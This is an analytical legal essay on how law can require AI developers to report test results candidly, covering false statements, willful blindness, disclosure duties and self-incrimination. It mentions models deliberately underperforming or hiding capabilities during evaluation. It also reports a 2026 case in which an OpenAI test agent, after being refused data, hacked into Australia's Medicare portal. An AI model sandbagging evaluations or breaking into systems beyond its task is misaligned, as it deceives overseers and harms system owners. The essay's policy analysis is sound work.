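A technical report can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer chooses which tests, model versions and scoring rules to report. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. She assumes that a model with the capability has a one-in-twelve chance of revealing it in each test, and that a model without it would never appear to have it. The developer runs twelve tests, one of which reveals the capability, but reports only the other eleven. If she believes those are all the tests it ran, she should lower her estimate to about 9%. The twelfth result would have raised it to 100%.

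A ban on false statements would not cover deception that uses only true ones. It would also tend to punish the wrong people, because a company with good lawyers can nearly always find a true sentence that gives the desired impression, while a junior engineer who answers a question badly on the telephone has no such help.

*Bronston* is weak support for narrow wording here. Burger's rule depends on a questioner who hears the answer and can follow it up at once. A regulator can send written questions after reading a report, but it first needs some reason to suspect that a twelfth test exists. The worry about frightened witnesses also doesn't apply to a scheduled written report. It makes sense to ban only false statements in interviews, but to also ban materially misleading ones in written reports.

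Regulators can also make the narrow wording work better by asking precise questions. A form could ask how many tests the developer started, how many it finished, how many showed any help, which version it tested and whether that is the version it plans to release. The developer could then no longer answer "eleven" or describe only the March version without making a false statement. Precise questions also give fair notice, since the developer knows exactly what the regulator wants.

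No form can cover every way of misleading people about a new technology, though. A developer could answer all of those questions correctly and still fail to mention that the model had behaved differently during the tests. The rules therefore also need a general ban on material half-truths, perhaps with civil fines for most violations and criminal penalties for deliberate deception. Prosecutors would then have to prove intent, because a scientist who forgets a caveat may write the same sentence as one who omits it to deceive the regulator.

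## What the speaker must have known

The sentence "testing found no such capability" could come from an employee who knew a test had found it, a manager who never read the results, or a scientist who read them and misunderstood. It misleads the regulator equally in each case, but most cover-up offenses punish only the employee who knew. A legislator who wants to punish the manager too has to lower the level of fault the offense requires, which will put some honest people at risk of punishment.

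Lawyers call the mental part of an offense *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Foster's *Mens Rea* (2021), a survey for Congress's research service, reports that a commission Congress created in 1966 found 78 different terms for it in Title 18 alone, with no consistent pattern. The Model Penal Code replaced such terms with five levels. Congress never enacted the Code's definitions, but federal courts sometimes look to them. The table adapts those levels to the developer's report and uses the statutory word "willful" for the top level instead of the Code's "purposely".

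| State of mind | What it means for the author of the sentence | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Willful | Knows that the sentence is false and, on the usual reading, that it is unlawful to write it | Section 1001 and the general perjury statute |
| Knowing | Knows that the sentence is false | Section 1623, on perjury in court |
| Reckless | Knows of a substantial, unjustifiable risk that it is false and writes it anyway | Civil suits under the US False Claims Act |
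| Negligent | Does not notice that risk, although a reasonable person would | EU merger filings, US customs declarations |
| Strict liability | May believe anything at all | A company's liability to investors under Section 11 of the Securities Act |

Most civil reporting rules are in the lower half of the table. The rule under which the European Commission fined Facebook over the WhatsApp takeover covers negligent answers as well as deliberate ones. Under US customs law, an importer who misdescribes goods can owe up to their full value for fraud, four times the unpaid duty for gross negligence, and twice the unpaid duty for ordinary negligence. An AI regulator could copy that structure and fine deliberate false statements far more heavily than careless ones.

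If a criminal statute doesn't mention state of mind, courts have to supply one. Foster explains that they normally presume Congress meant to require at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. They make an exception for some regulatory offenses, especially when the penalty is light and the defendant is well placed to discover the facts. A developer is well placed to discover what its own tests found, so if an AI reporting law didn't mention state of mind, a court could read it as requiring knowledge or as not requiring it.

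### Knowing that the lie is illegal

The meaning of "willfully" in Section 1001 has been disputed for decades. The Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, states that the word means "no more than that the forbidden act was done deliberately and with knowledge". The Department later changed its position, as its filing in the case of John Natale shows. Natale was a vascular surgeon whose reports described more complicated operations than he had performed. A jury acquitted him of fraud but convicted him under a health-care statute worded like Section 1001. In March 2014, the government's lawyers, Verrilli, Raman and Lieberman, argued in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that prosecutors did not have to prove that Natale intended to deceive anyone, but accepted that they had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

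Six weeks later, in *Russell v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court set aside another conviction because the government had conceded an error. At the time, six appeals courts required only a deliberate statement that the speaker knew to be false, while three required an intent to deceive.

The government's reading makes little difference to a company that files a scheduled report with the help of lawyers, because its staff can hardly deny knowing that lying to a regulator is illegal. It matters more for a junior engineer who answers a question by phone. A regulator can remove most of the doubt about what a speaker knew by printing a warning on its forms.

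Perjury depends on what the witness believes, so a sincere witness is safe even if her belief is foolish. But California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. A head of testing who has read only eleven of the twelve files, and has no idea what the last one contains, would fall under this rule if she swore flatly that no test showed any sign of the capability. She could still truthfully swear that she read eleven files and saw no sign of it in them.

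### Arthur Andersen and "corruptly"

Most obstruction statutes use the word "corruptly", and the leading case on it is the Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). On October 9, 2001, as Enron's finances were failing, a lawyer at Andersen, Enron's auditor, noted that a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation was "highly probable". Three days later she suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document retention policy, which told staff what to keep and what to discard. Partners repeated the reminder at several meetings, and employees destroyed large numbers of documents. The Commission served a subpoena on November 8, and the next day a secretary sent round an email saying "No more shredding".

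Prosecutors charged Andersen with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge told jurors they could convict even if the firm "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". At the prosecutors' request, she also removed "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and let jurors convict if the firm had meant merely to "impede" the government's fact-finding.

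The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that a mother who advises her son to use his right to silence also impedes the government. Companies commonly have document retention policies, partly to keep information from outsiders, and a manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances. The Court held that only a person "conscious of wrongdoing" can knowingly and corruptly persuade someone. It also faulted the jury instructions for letting jurors convict without a link to any particular proceeding that the firm foresaw.

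Suppose the developer's server keeps test logs for ninety days and a manager reminds his staff not to save extra copies. If he is worried about storage costs, *Andersen* protects him. If he has just written that an inquiry into the twelfth test is "highly probable", a properly instructed jury could still convict him, because the same reminder now has a different purpose. His lawyers would argue that he sincerely thought the policy made the deletion lawful, and the jury would have to decide whether to believe them. *Andersen* helps him less under Sections 1503 and 1505, because they use "corruptly" without "knowingly" and Rehnquist called the comparison with them inexact.

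### Willful blindness

A person who avoids learning a fact can sometimes be punished as if he knew it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. SEB had patented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where such products usually carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patent, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed the patent and gave a favorable opinion.

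The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent, but that willful blindness counted as knowledge. To be willfully blind under Justice Alito's opinion, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough. Pentalpha met the test, mainly because Alito could think of no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

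Justice Kennedy dissented. He thought that a person can see a high probability of something and still conclude that it isn't so, and that such a person does not know it. He also doubted that blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, since people may have good reasons not to look. In AI testing, an executive may have such a reason for not reading the twelfth log if it contains instructions for making a pathogen and the company limits who can see them. She could still ask whether the test succeeded.

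Kennedy complained that the Court seemed to approve the willful blindness doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without having heard from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* also noted that the decision could reach that far. Prosecutors had used the doctrine in false-statement cases long before. The Department of Justice's guidance suggests that either reckless disregard for the truth or a conscious effort to avoid learning it can count as knowledge under Section 1001. A jury charge quoted in *United States v. William Byron* required both. After *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor who can show only recklessness has a weak case.

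### How a company comes to know something

A company's knowledge has to come from its employees, and one guilty employee is usually enough to convict it. *Significant Meaninglessness*, a commentary on Andersen's trial, reports that the judge told jurors they could convict the firm if a single agent, such as a partner, was guilty. Federal courts generally apply the same rule even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

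A person can be guilty of a false statement that someone else signs. If the head of testing removes the twelfth result from the file and an unsuspecting executive signs the report, the head of testing has committed a crime and the executive has not. Section 2 of Title 18 punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The company is probably also guilty because of what she did.

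It is harder to determine what a speaker knew when several employees each know something and nobody lies. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) considered the case of a bank that had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On thirty-one occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks, each for less than that amount, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank.

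The trial judge had told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew it all. Bownes approved this "collective knowledge" instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among departments and should not escape liability merely because no single person had all of it.

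The instruction did not combine employees' intentions in the same way. Jurors still had to find that one employee had willfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". With this direct evidence against one employee, the prosecution might have won without relying on collective knowledge.

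Later courts have resisted extending the theory to false statements. In *Southland* (2004), a securities case, the federal appeals court in New Orleans looked at the state of mind of the officials who made, approved or supplied information for a statement, rather than at everything known across the company. In *Science Applications International* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a False Claims Act verdict because jurors might have found guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees knew innocently.

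These courts have the better argument where a rule punishes lying. A tester may know the twelfth result but not what the report says, while the report's author knows the wording but not the result. Combining their knowledge shows that the company had the information to avoid the error, but not that anyone meant to deceive the regulator. "Flagrant organizational indifference" describes the company's fault better. If managers had kept bad results from reaching the people who wrote reports, or had ignored repeated warnings that this was happening, it would be fair to punish the company for that.

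### Three errors without an obvious liar

Three changes to the running case show how much the outcome depends on the required state of mind. Suppose the report now says "the model cannot substantially help with this task" when the model can, so that the statement is clearly false.

| What happened | Knowledge required, including willful blindness | Recklessness required | Negligence required |
|---|---|---|---|
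| The signing officer never saw run twelve | Not liable, unless she suspected the result and avoided it | Liable only if she knew the review was unreliable | Liable if a reasonable officer would have asked for all the results |
| The testers suspected that the model was underperforming deliberately but did not check | Liable only if they thought it highly probable and took steps to avoid finding out | Probably liable | Liable if a competent tester would have checked |
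| The company chose not to test at all | Usually not liable | Probably liable | Almost certainly liable |

The signing officer's position depends on why the twelfth result never reached her. If an assistant lost the file, she did nothing wrong. If she told the testers to send her "only the clean runs", she gave an instruction that makes sense mainly as a way to avoid bad news, much as Pentalpha kept a fact from its lawyer. The company's liability could still depend on someone else, such as a tester who supplied a summary he knew was incomplete.

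The testers' case depends on how strongly they suspected the model and on whether doing nothing counts as a deliberate action. A tester who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is holding back is aware of a substantial risk, but probably does not believe there is a high probability of it. Alito's opinion requires "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, but it also cites, as agreeing with its test, an appeals court decision that treats an intentional failure to investigate as enough. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the testers had canceled a planned check or told a colleague not to write down her concerns.

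A company that never tests its model may have no belief about what the model can do. If it skipped the tests to save money, it was not avoiding a fact that it thought probable. Even when willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, it does not make a true statement false. A developer that has not looked for a capability tells the literal truth when it writes "we know of no such capability," so a prosecutor would probably need a ban on misleading statements to challenge it.

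### Whether the law rewards ignorance

A rule that punishes only knowing lies gives developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing such a capability, and that reporting it would cause a delay costing $50 million. A developer that tests and reports honestly pays $11 million on average, while one that never tests pays nothing under the rule, however dangerous its model turns out to be.

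This overstates the temptation not to test, because developers also want to know what they are selling and to avoid lawsuits after an accident. But those reasons for testing are weakest when the harm would fall mainly on strangers and be hard to trace to the model.

A legislator could respond by punishing reckless statements. A developer that skips the test and asserts that its model is safe would then be fined only if the model has the capability and somebody later proves it. If there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability and a 20% chance that somebody then proves it, the developer is fined 4% of the time, so the fine would have to be $275 million to outweigh the $11 million cost of testing. A duty to test works with a much smaller fine because inspectors can see whether a test took place without knowing what it would have found. If they catch 90% of developers that skip the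 test, a fine of just over $12 million is enough.

A duty to test has its own drawbacks. Somebody must decide which tests to require, and a list written this year may miss the dangers of next year's models. Developers may run the required tests as cheaply as possible and stop there. A regulator can require a reasonable effort to draw out the model's abilities instead of listing exact methods, but that brings back arguments about what is reasonable. Small developers would also bear the expense even when their models pose little danger.

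Recklessness standards are more flexible, and they cover a developer that performs every required test while ignoring an obvious problem. Their main drawback is uncertainty for careful people. Almost every statement about what a model cannot do carries some risk of being wrong, and after an accident a jury may find that risk more obvious than it was. Testers may respond with excessive caveats, as they might under a ban on misleading statements, and may also keep their doubts out of email. The Model Penal Code limits this danger by requiring a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Punishing recklessness only with civil fines, and reserving prison for knowing lies, would limit it further.

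The doctrine of willful blindness requires no new rule, and it punishes people who are close to being liars. But it covers few of the developers who create the problem, because most can truthfully say they were busy, optimistic or unsure. Stretching the doctrine to cover them would turn it into a negligence standard. A duty to test addresses the missing information more directly, and a civil recklessness rule can cover developers that test badly.

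### Statements made in good faith and reasonably

Some statutes, such as California's frontier AI statute, ban false statements broadly and then exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith requires that the speaker honestly believed what she said, and reasonableness requires that a sensible person in her position could have believed it too. Because a speaker must meet both conditions, the rule is close to a negligence standard and much stricter than Section 1001. A witness who escapes a perjury charge because she sincerely believed her false testimony could still be liable under such a rule if her belief was unreasonable.

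The defense protects the people whom a broad ban would treat most unfairly. A scientist who describes the twelfth result as a probable scoring error, after a colleague has rechecked it, should not be liable if later research proves them both wrong. An officer who relies on a sound internal review should not be liable for one hidden file. The defense would also cover testers whose model concealed its ability in a way no known method could detect.

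A good-faith defense does not protect a developer that thinks of an excuse afterward. Suppose the staff believed that the twelfth test showed "substantial help", but the company's lawyers later find a plausible definition that excludes it. The definition may be reasonable, but nobody relied on it in good faith. In *SuperValu* (2023), a False Claims Act case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court similarly held that liability depends on what defendants actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

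The defense is weakest where it compares a company with the rest of its industry. If hardly any developer checks whether its models underperform deliberately, a company can argue that it was reasonable to skip the check too. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but he still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI testing, although judges may hesitate to decide which tests are obvious when the experts disagree.

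The defense could also excuse ignorance if "the circumstances" include only what the signing officer knew. If she saw eleven clean results and nobody mentioned a twelfth, her statement looks reasonable. Section 11 of the Securities Act handles this better. The company is liable even for innocent errors, but its directors can defend themselves by showing they had reasonable grounds for their belief "after reasonable investigation". Adding those words to an AI candor rule would require the officer to ask how many tests the staff had run. A legislature should also deny the company the defense when someone who ran the tests or helped write the report knew it was false. Otherwise, the company could keep the defense by choosing a signer who knew nothing.

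Even a well-drafted version applies only to the moment when the developer made its statement. If a tester finds the twelfth log a month after the officer signed the report, the report was still reasonable when signed, and the company can leave the error uncorrected unless another rule requires a correction.

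## Duties to tell: candor, certification and the right to stay silent

Suppose a tester finds the twelfth log a month after the developer filed an honest but mistaken report, and the chief executive decides to tell nobody outside the company. She probably has not violated Section 1001 unless some other rule required her to speak.

Bans on lying apply only to statements, so they don't cover a person who stays silent. A duty to speak is harder to obey than a ban on lying because someone has to decide what to report, to whom and how soon. Legislators therefore tend to impose it on people who hold information that others badly need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Lawyers call it a duty of candor, an obligation to volunteer relevant information and correct errors as well as not to lie.

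### A lawyer who learns that the evidence was false

American lawyers owe courts a duty of candor under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. A lawyer may not knowingly offer false evidence. If she later learns that material evidence from her, her client or a witness she called was false, she must take "reasonable remedial measures". According to the official commentary, she should first privately urge the client to correct the evidence. If that fails, and withdrawing from the case would not undo the damage, she must tell the court. The duty overrides her usual obligation to keep a client's secrets, and it lasts until the proceeding ends.

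In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant's right to a lawyer does not include a right to help with perjury. Emanuel Whiteside, on trial for murder in Iowa, had always said he saw no gun in the victim's hand. Shortly before the trial, he told his lawyer that he would testify to seeing "something metallic". The lawyer replied that he would inform the judge if he did. Whiteside left the detail out, the jury convicted him, and he argued that the threat had violated his right to a lawyer.

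If the developer's lawyer had offered the report as evidence at a formal agency hearing and then saw the twelfth log, Rule 3.3 would require her to get the report corrected. The rule would probably not apply if the company had just sent the report to the regulator, because it covers an agency only when the agency acts like a court. It also requires actual knowledge, so a lawyer who merely suspects that a twelfth log exists can keep quiet.

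A less famous part of Rule 3.3 suits AI reports better. When a judge hears only one side, for example on an emergency request, the lawyer must disclose every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client, which she could normally leave to her opponent. A regulator reading a developer's safety report is in a similar position, since nobody is there to argue the other side and the developer holds the logs. That is a good reason to require full candor in reports filed before a release, though a weaker one if an independent evaluator has tested the same model thoroughly.

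### Two working days

Nuclear regulators have required this kind of candor from companies for decades. In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) penalized the Virginia Electric and Power Company for failing to pass on information about a geological fault at its North Anna plant. The law at the time referred to "material false statements", and the NRC held that an omission could count as one even without intent to deceive. A federal appeals court upheld that reading in 1978. The result was sensible, but "false statement" was an odd label for an omission because it implied that the company had lied.

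In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted 10 CFR 50.9. The first part of the rule requires the information that a license holder gives the NRC, and the records it has to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It does not mention state of mind. The second part requires the license holder to notify the NRC, within two working days, of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety, even if no form requires that information.

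Under a similar AI rule, the developer's original sentence would be a violation whether or not its author knew about the twelfth test. A report that accurately described eleven tests and omitted the twelfth would also be a violation. The chief executive who learned of the log a month later would have two working days to report it, if the company had recognized its importance.

That proviso protects companies from being judged in hindsight, since almost any routine reading can look significant after an accident. But it also helps a company whose staff never ask what a strange result means. Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, and other NRC rules requiring operators to find and fix safety problems, partly make up for this. An AI regulator that copied only the duty to notify would have neither the inspectors nor those rules.

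The NRC applied the first part of the rule after a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the agency had asked operators about cracks around the openings in reactor lids. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, sent letters that overstated how well its staff had inspected the lid, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Weeks later, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, partly for incomplete and inaccurate information. The company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two engineers of misleading the NRC. An AI regulator could also combine civil fines for inaccurate reports with criminal charges against people who knew the reports were inaccurate.

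### The Hillsborough bill

A bill now before the British Parliament would impose a duty of candor mainly on public servants. It responds to the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, when a crush at a football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters and police wrongly blamed the crowd. South Yorkshire Police and its lawyers altered many officers' statements, in some cases removing criticism of the force. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two former officers and a solicitor over those changes. He ruled that the changes could not amount to perverting the course of justice, because the force had prepared the statements for a public inquiry that was not part of the justice system.

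The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* would close that gap. Public authorities and officials with information relevant to an inquiry would have to notify the person leading it without waiting for a request. If that person then gave a direction, they would also have to hand over the information, point out anything likely to be especially significant, and correct errors or omissions in what they had already provided. Section 1001 imposes no such duty to correct in the case of the late-discovered log.

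Breaking the duty in order to impede an inquiry would carry up to two years in prison. Recklessness would be enough for liability under most of these obligations, but not for a failure to notify. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Notes* (2026), nobody would have to search their files speculatively for material that might be relevant to an inquiry.

The duty would extend to some private companies, including those that had a direct contract with a public authority and whose work had a significant impact on the public. The Ministry of Justice gives an example based on the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent branch managers. A company that supplied such software could fall under the duty. An AI developer could too, if it sold the health service a model for sorting patients, the model's mistakes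 harmed many of them, and an inquiry followed. If the health service had bought the model through a reseller, the developer would have no direct contract and would fall under the duty only if it had responsibilities under health and safety law.

The bill also makes it an offense for public authorities and officials to mislead the public through serious dishonesty, including by "concealment" or "obfuscation". An official at a government testing institute who announced twelve clean results after seeing the last one fail might commit that offense. The offense doesn't cover private companies, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that made the same announcement.

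Somers-Joce (2025), in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour*, notes that the bill's duty would generally apply earlier than existing disclosure duties in public law. It would still apply late for AI, because it depends on an inquiry or inquest and does not cover routine reports to a regulator. Ministers could extend it to other kinds of investigation.

The bill is not yet law, though MPs backed it unanimously on July 14, 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs* (2026). By October it had reached its second reading in the House of Lords, as Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* reports, and it still had to pass its remaining stages there.

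### Making an officer sign

A company can hide a fact from outsiders by first hiding it from its own leaders. After Enron and several other large companies collapsed, their executives claimed they had not known how subordinates had produced the accounts. Congress made that excuse harder to use when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the offense of falsifying or destroying records.

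Section 302 of the act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls that bring important information to them and that they have recently evaluated those controls. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in them.

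In an AI version, an officer who never saw the result of the twelfth test could truthfully certify that she knew of no error. But she would also have to certify that she had a working system for bringing such results to her. If managers had been filtering out bad news for months, she would have to explain why her evaluation of that system missed it. This addresses the ignorant signer more directly than willful blindness does, because a prosecutor or regulator would not have to show that she suspected anything about that particular test.

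Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million if she does so "willfully". Congress did not explain how an officer could knowingly sign a false certificate without doing so willfully, and an AI statute should avoid the same ambiguity.

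Criminal certification has limits even when the fraud is enormous. Richard Scrushy, who founded the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under Section 906. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and some testified that he had directed it. He blamed them, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge. Certification probably does more good before the signing, by prompting a nervous officer to ask her staff how many tests they ran.

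### Lying to the evaluator

Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects the private auditors on whom investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rely. Company officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, may not fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the company's financial statements misleading. The SEC's rule under this section also covers people who should have known that their action could have that result. Its examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel an auditor's other contracts.

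The same protection matters for AI wherever the state relies on a private evaluator to assess a developer, because a deceived evaluator may unknowingly give the regulator a false conclusion. After *Blankenship*, Section 1001 is an uncertain remedy for that deception, and a weaker one if the evaluator reports to the public instead of an agency.

A ban modeled on Section 303 would avoid these difficulties because the offense would be complete when the developer misled the evaluator. It would also cover conduct that a ban on false statements would probably miss, such as handing over a weakened copy of the model without describing it, or threatening to end access unless the evaluator dropped the twelfth test from its report.

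Copying this ban would not by itself give AI evaluators the advantages that financial auditors have. Public companies must hire an auditor, professional standards specify what an audit involves, and a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. An AI developer that can choose whether to invite an evaluator could respond to the ban by inviting none. The ban therefore works best alongside a requirement to have the model evaluated and a definition of who counts as an evaluator.

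### Who can refuse to answer

A duty to tell may require people to reveal their own crimes. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a person from being "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". If the head of testing deleted the twelfth log, she can refuse to answer questions about it under oath.

Her company cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a grand jury was investigating the tobacco industry for breaches of competition law. Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that supplied the industry, refused to hand over company documents. The Supreme Court held that he could not claim the privilege on the company's behalf, because a corporation receives its powers from the state, which may investigate whether it has abused them. But the Court agreed that the demand for documents was unreasonably broad, so companies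 still have some protection against sweeping searches.

The Court took this further in *Braswell* (1988). Randy Braswell was president of two small companies whose other directors were his wife and his mother. He argued that handing over the companies' records would amount to personal testimony that the records existed and that he had them. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them for the companies, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had personally handed them over. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought it a fiction to say that Braswell was acting only for the companies when the evidence might send him to prison.

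| What a US investigator demands | Can the developer refuse because the answer is incriminating? | Can the head of testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's log of the twelfth test | No | No, if she holds it for the company |
| The company's written answers about what the test found | No, it must find someone who can give them | She can decline to be that person |
| Her testimony about who deleted the log | She has the privilege, not the company | Yes, if the truth could help convict her |

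In the United States, the privilege against self-incrimination does little to prevent a broad duty of candor on developers. A duty on each engineer to report her own violations would be easier to challenge. In *Marchetti* (1968), the Supreme Court would not let the government punish a gambler for failing to register, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution for gambling. In *Byers* (1971), it let California require drivers to stop after an accident and leave their names. Building AI models is a lawful activity like driving, which would help the government defend a reporting duty. But a question such as "Did you delete the log?" looks much more like a demand for a confession than a request for a driver's name does.

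An investigator who needs testimony from the head of testing can offer her immunity, a binding promise that prosecutors will not use her answers, or evidence derived from them, against her. She can then no longer refuse to answer on the ground that she might incriminate herself, but prosecuting her becomes much harder.

EU law gives companies a narrow privilege against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), a French chemical company objected to the European Commission's questions about a suspected price-fixing cartel. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers helped to prove a breach, but that the Commission could not make it admit the breach. By that reasoning, an EU authority could ask an AI developer how many tests it ran and what each one found, but could not demand that it explain what it had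 done to conceal the twelfth test. Drafters can avoid most of this difficulty by relying on factual questions, which are usually more useful.

English courts more generously let companies claim the ordinary privilege against self-incrimination, and the Hillsborough bill would not change that. The Ministry of Justice and Cabinet Office's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum* explains that existing protections against self-incrimination would apply to the new duty, and that any extension to other investigations must include those protections. An AI developer under that duty might therefore have to correct a harmless mistake but be allowed to stay silent about a criminal one.

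### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what can go wrong when a company delays disclosure, even without a proven lie. Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, has a website where researchers can look up statistics. On June 19, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Information Age that the material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

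OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing old test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also objected to the use of a public mailbox.

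Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI told Australia anything false. Its email said the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. A ban on lying would not have covered the 29 days before that email, because OpenAI had not yet told Australia anything.

The delay still mattered because anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Officials were responsible for the last five of those days. Documents the government released in November also show that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, and that a ministerial briefing classed it as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Earlier notice would not necessarily have produced a fast response, but officials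 could not begin to respond until OpenAI told them.

OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That explanation is partly convincing, because the facts kept changing. In September Albanese mentioned three other government websites that the company's agents might have visited, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had accessed data on at least five in total. But the need to investigate does not justify four weeks of silence, because Services Australia had its own server logs and could have helped establish what the agent had done.

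OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely conceded this at a parliamentary hearing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The duties described above would have produced quite different results if Australia had applied similar rules to OpenAI.

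| Rule | What starts the duty | Would it have required notice in August? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | Making a statement, or a separate duty to disclose | No |
| Model Rule 3.3 | Learning that evidence already given to a court was false | No |
| 10 CFR 50.9 | Identifying information as significant for safety | Yes, by August 14, if OpenAI had judged it significant |
| Hillsborough bill | The existence of an inquiry or inquest | No |
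| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 302 | The next scheduled report | Only if a report was due |

Only the nuclear rule comes close, and OpenAI might have avoided even that one by deciding that a leak of file names was not significant. A better rule for AI agents would start the reporting period when a developer has good reason to believe that its agent entered someone else's system without permission, and would name the official whom the developer must notify. Some AI statutes already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting system, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

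Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. A company in OpenAI's position could not refuse to report in Australia for fear of incriminating itself, because the High Court held in *Caltex* (1993) that corporations do not have the privilege against self-incrimination.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company that fears punishment for what it says can respond by saying less. Suppose no rule requires a developer to publish a detailed account of all twelve tests, but doing so would earn it goodwill worth $100,000. If a false account carries an $11 million fine, and courts mistake honest accounts for false ones 2% of the time, publishing would cost an honest developer $220,000 in fines on average. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so the developer will keep the details to itself.

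Evidence from financial markets suggests that the threat of lawsuits discourages some disclosures and prompts others. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts, and Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology firms then issued more forecasts. But Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that fear of lawsuits also makes companies release bad news early, since shareholders are more likely to sue if it comes as a shock.

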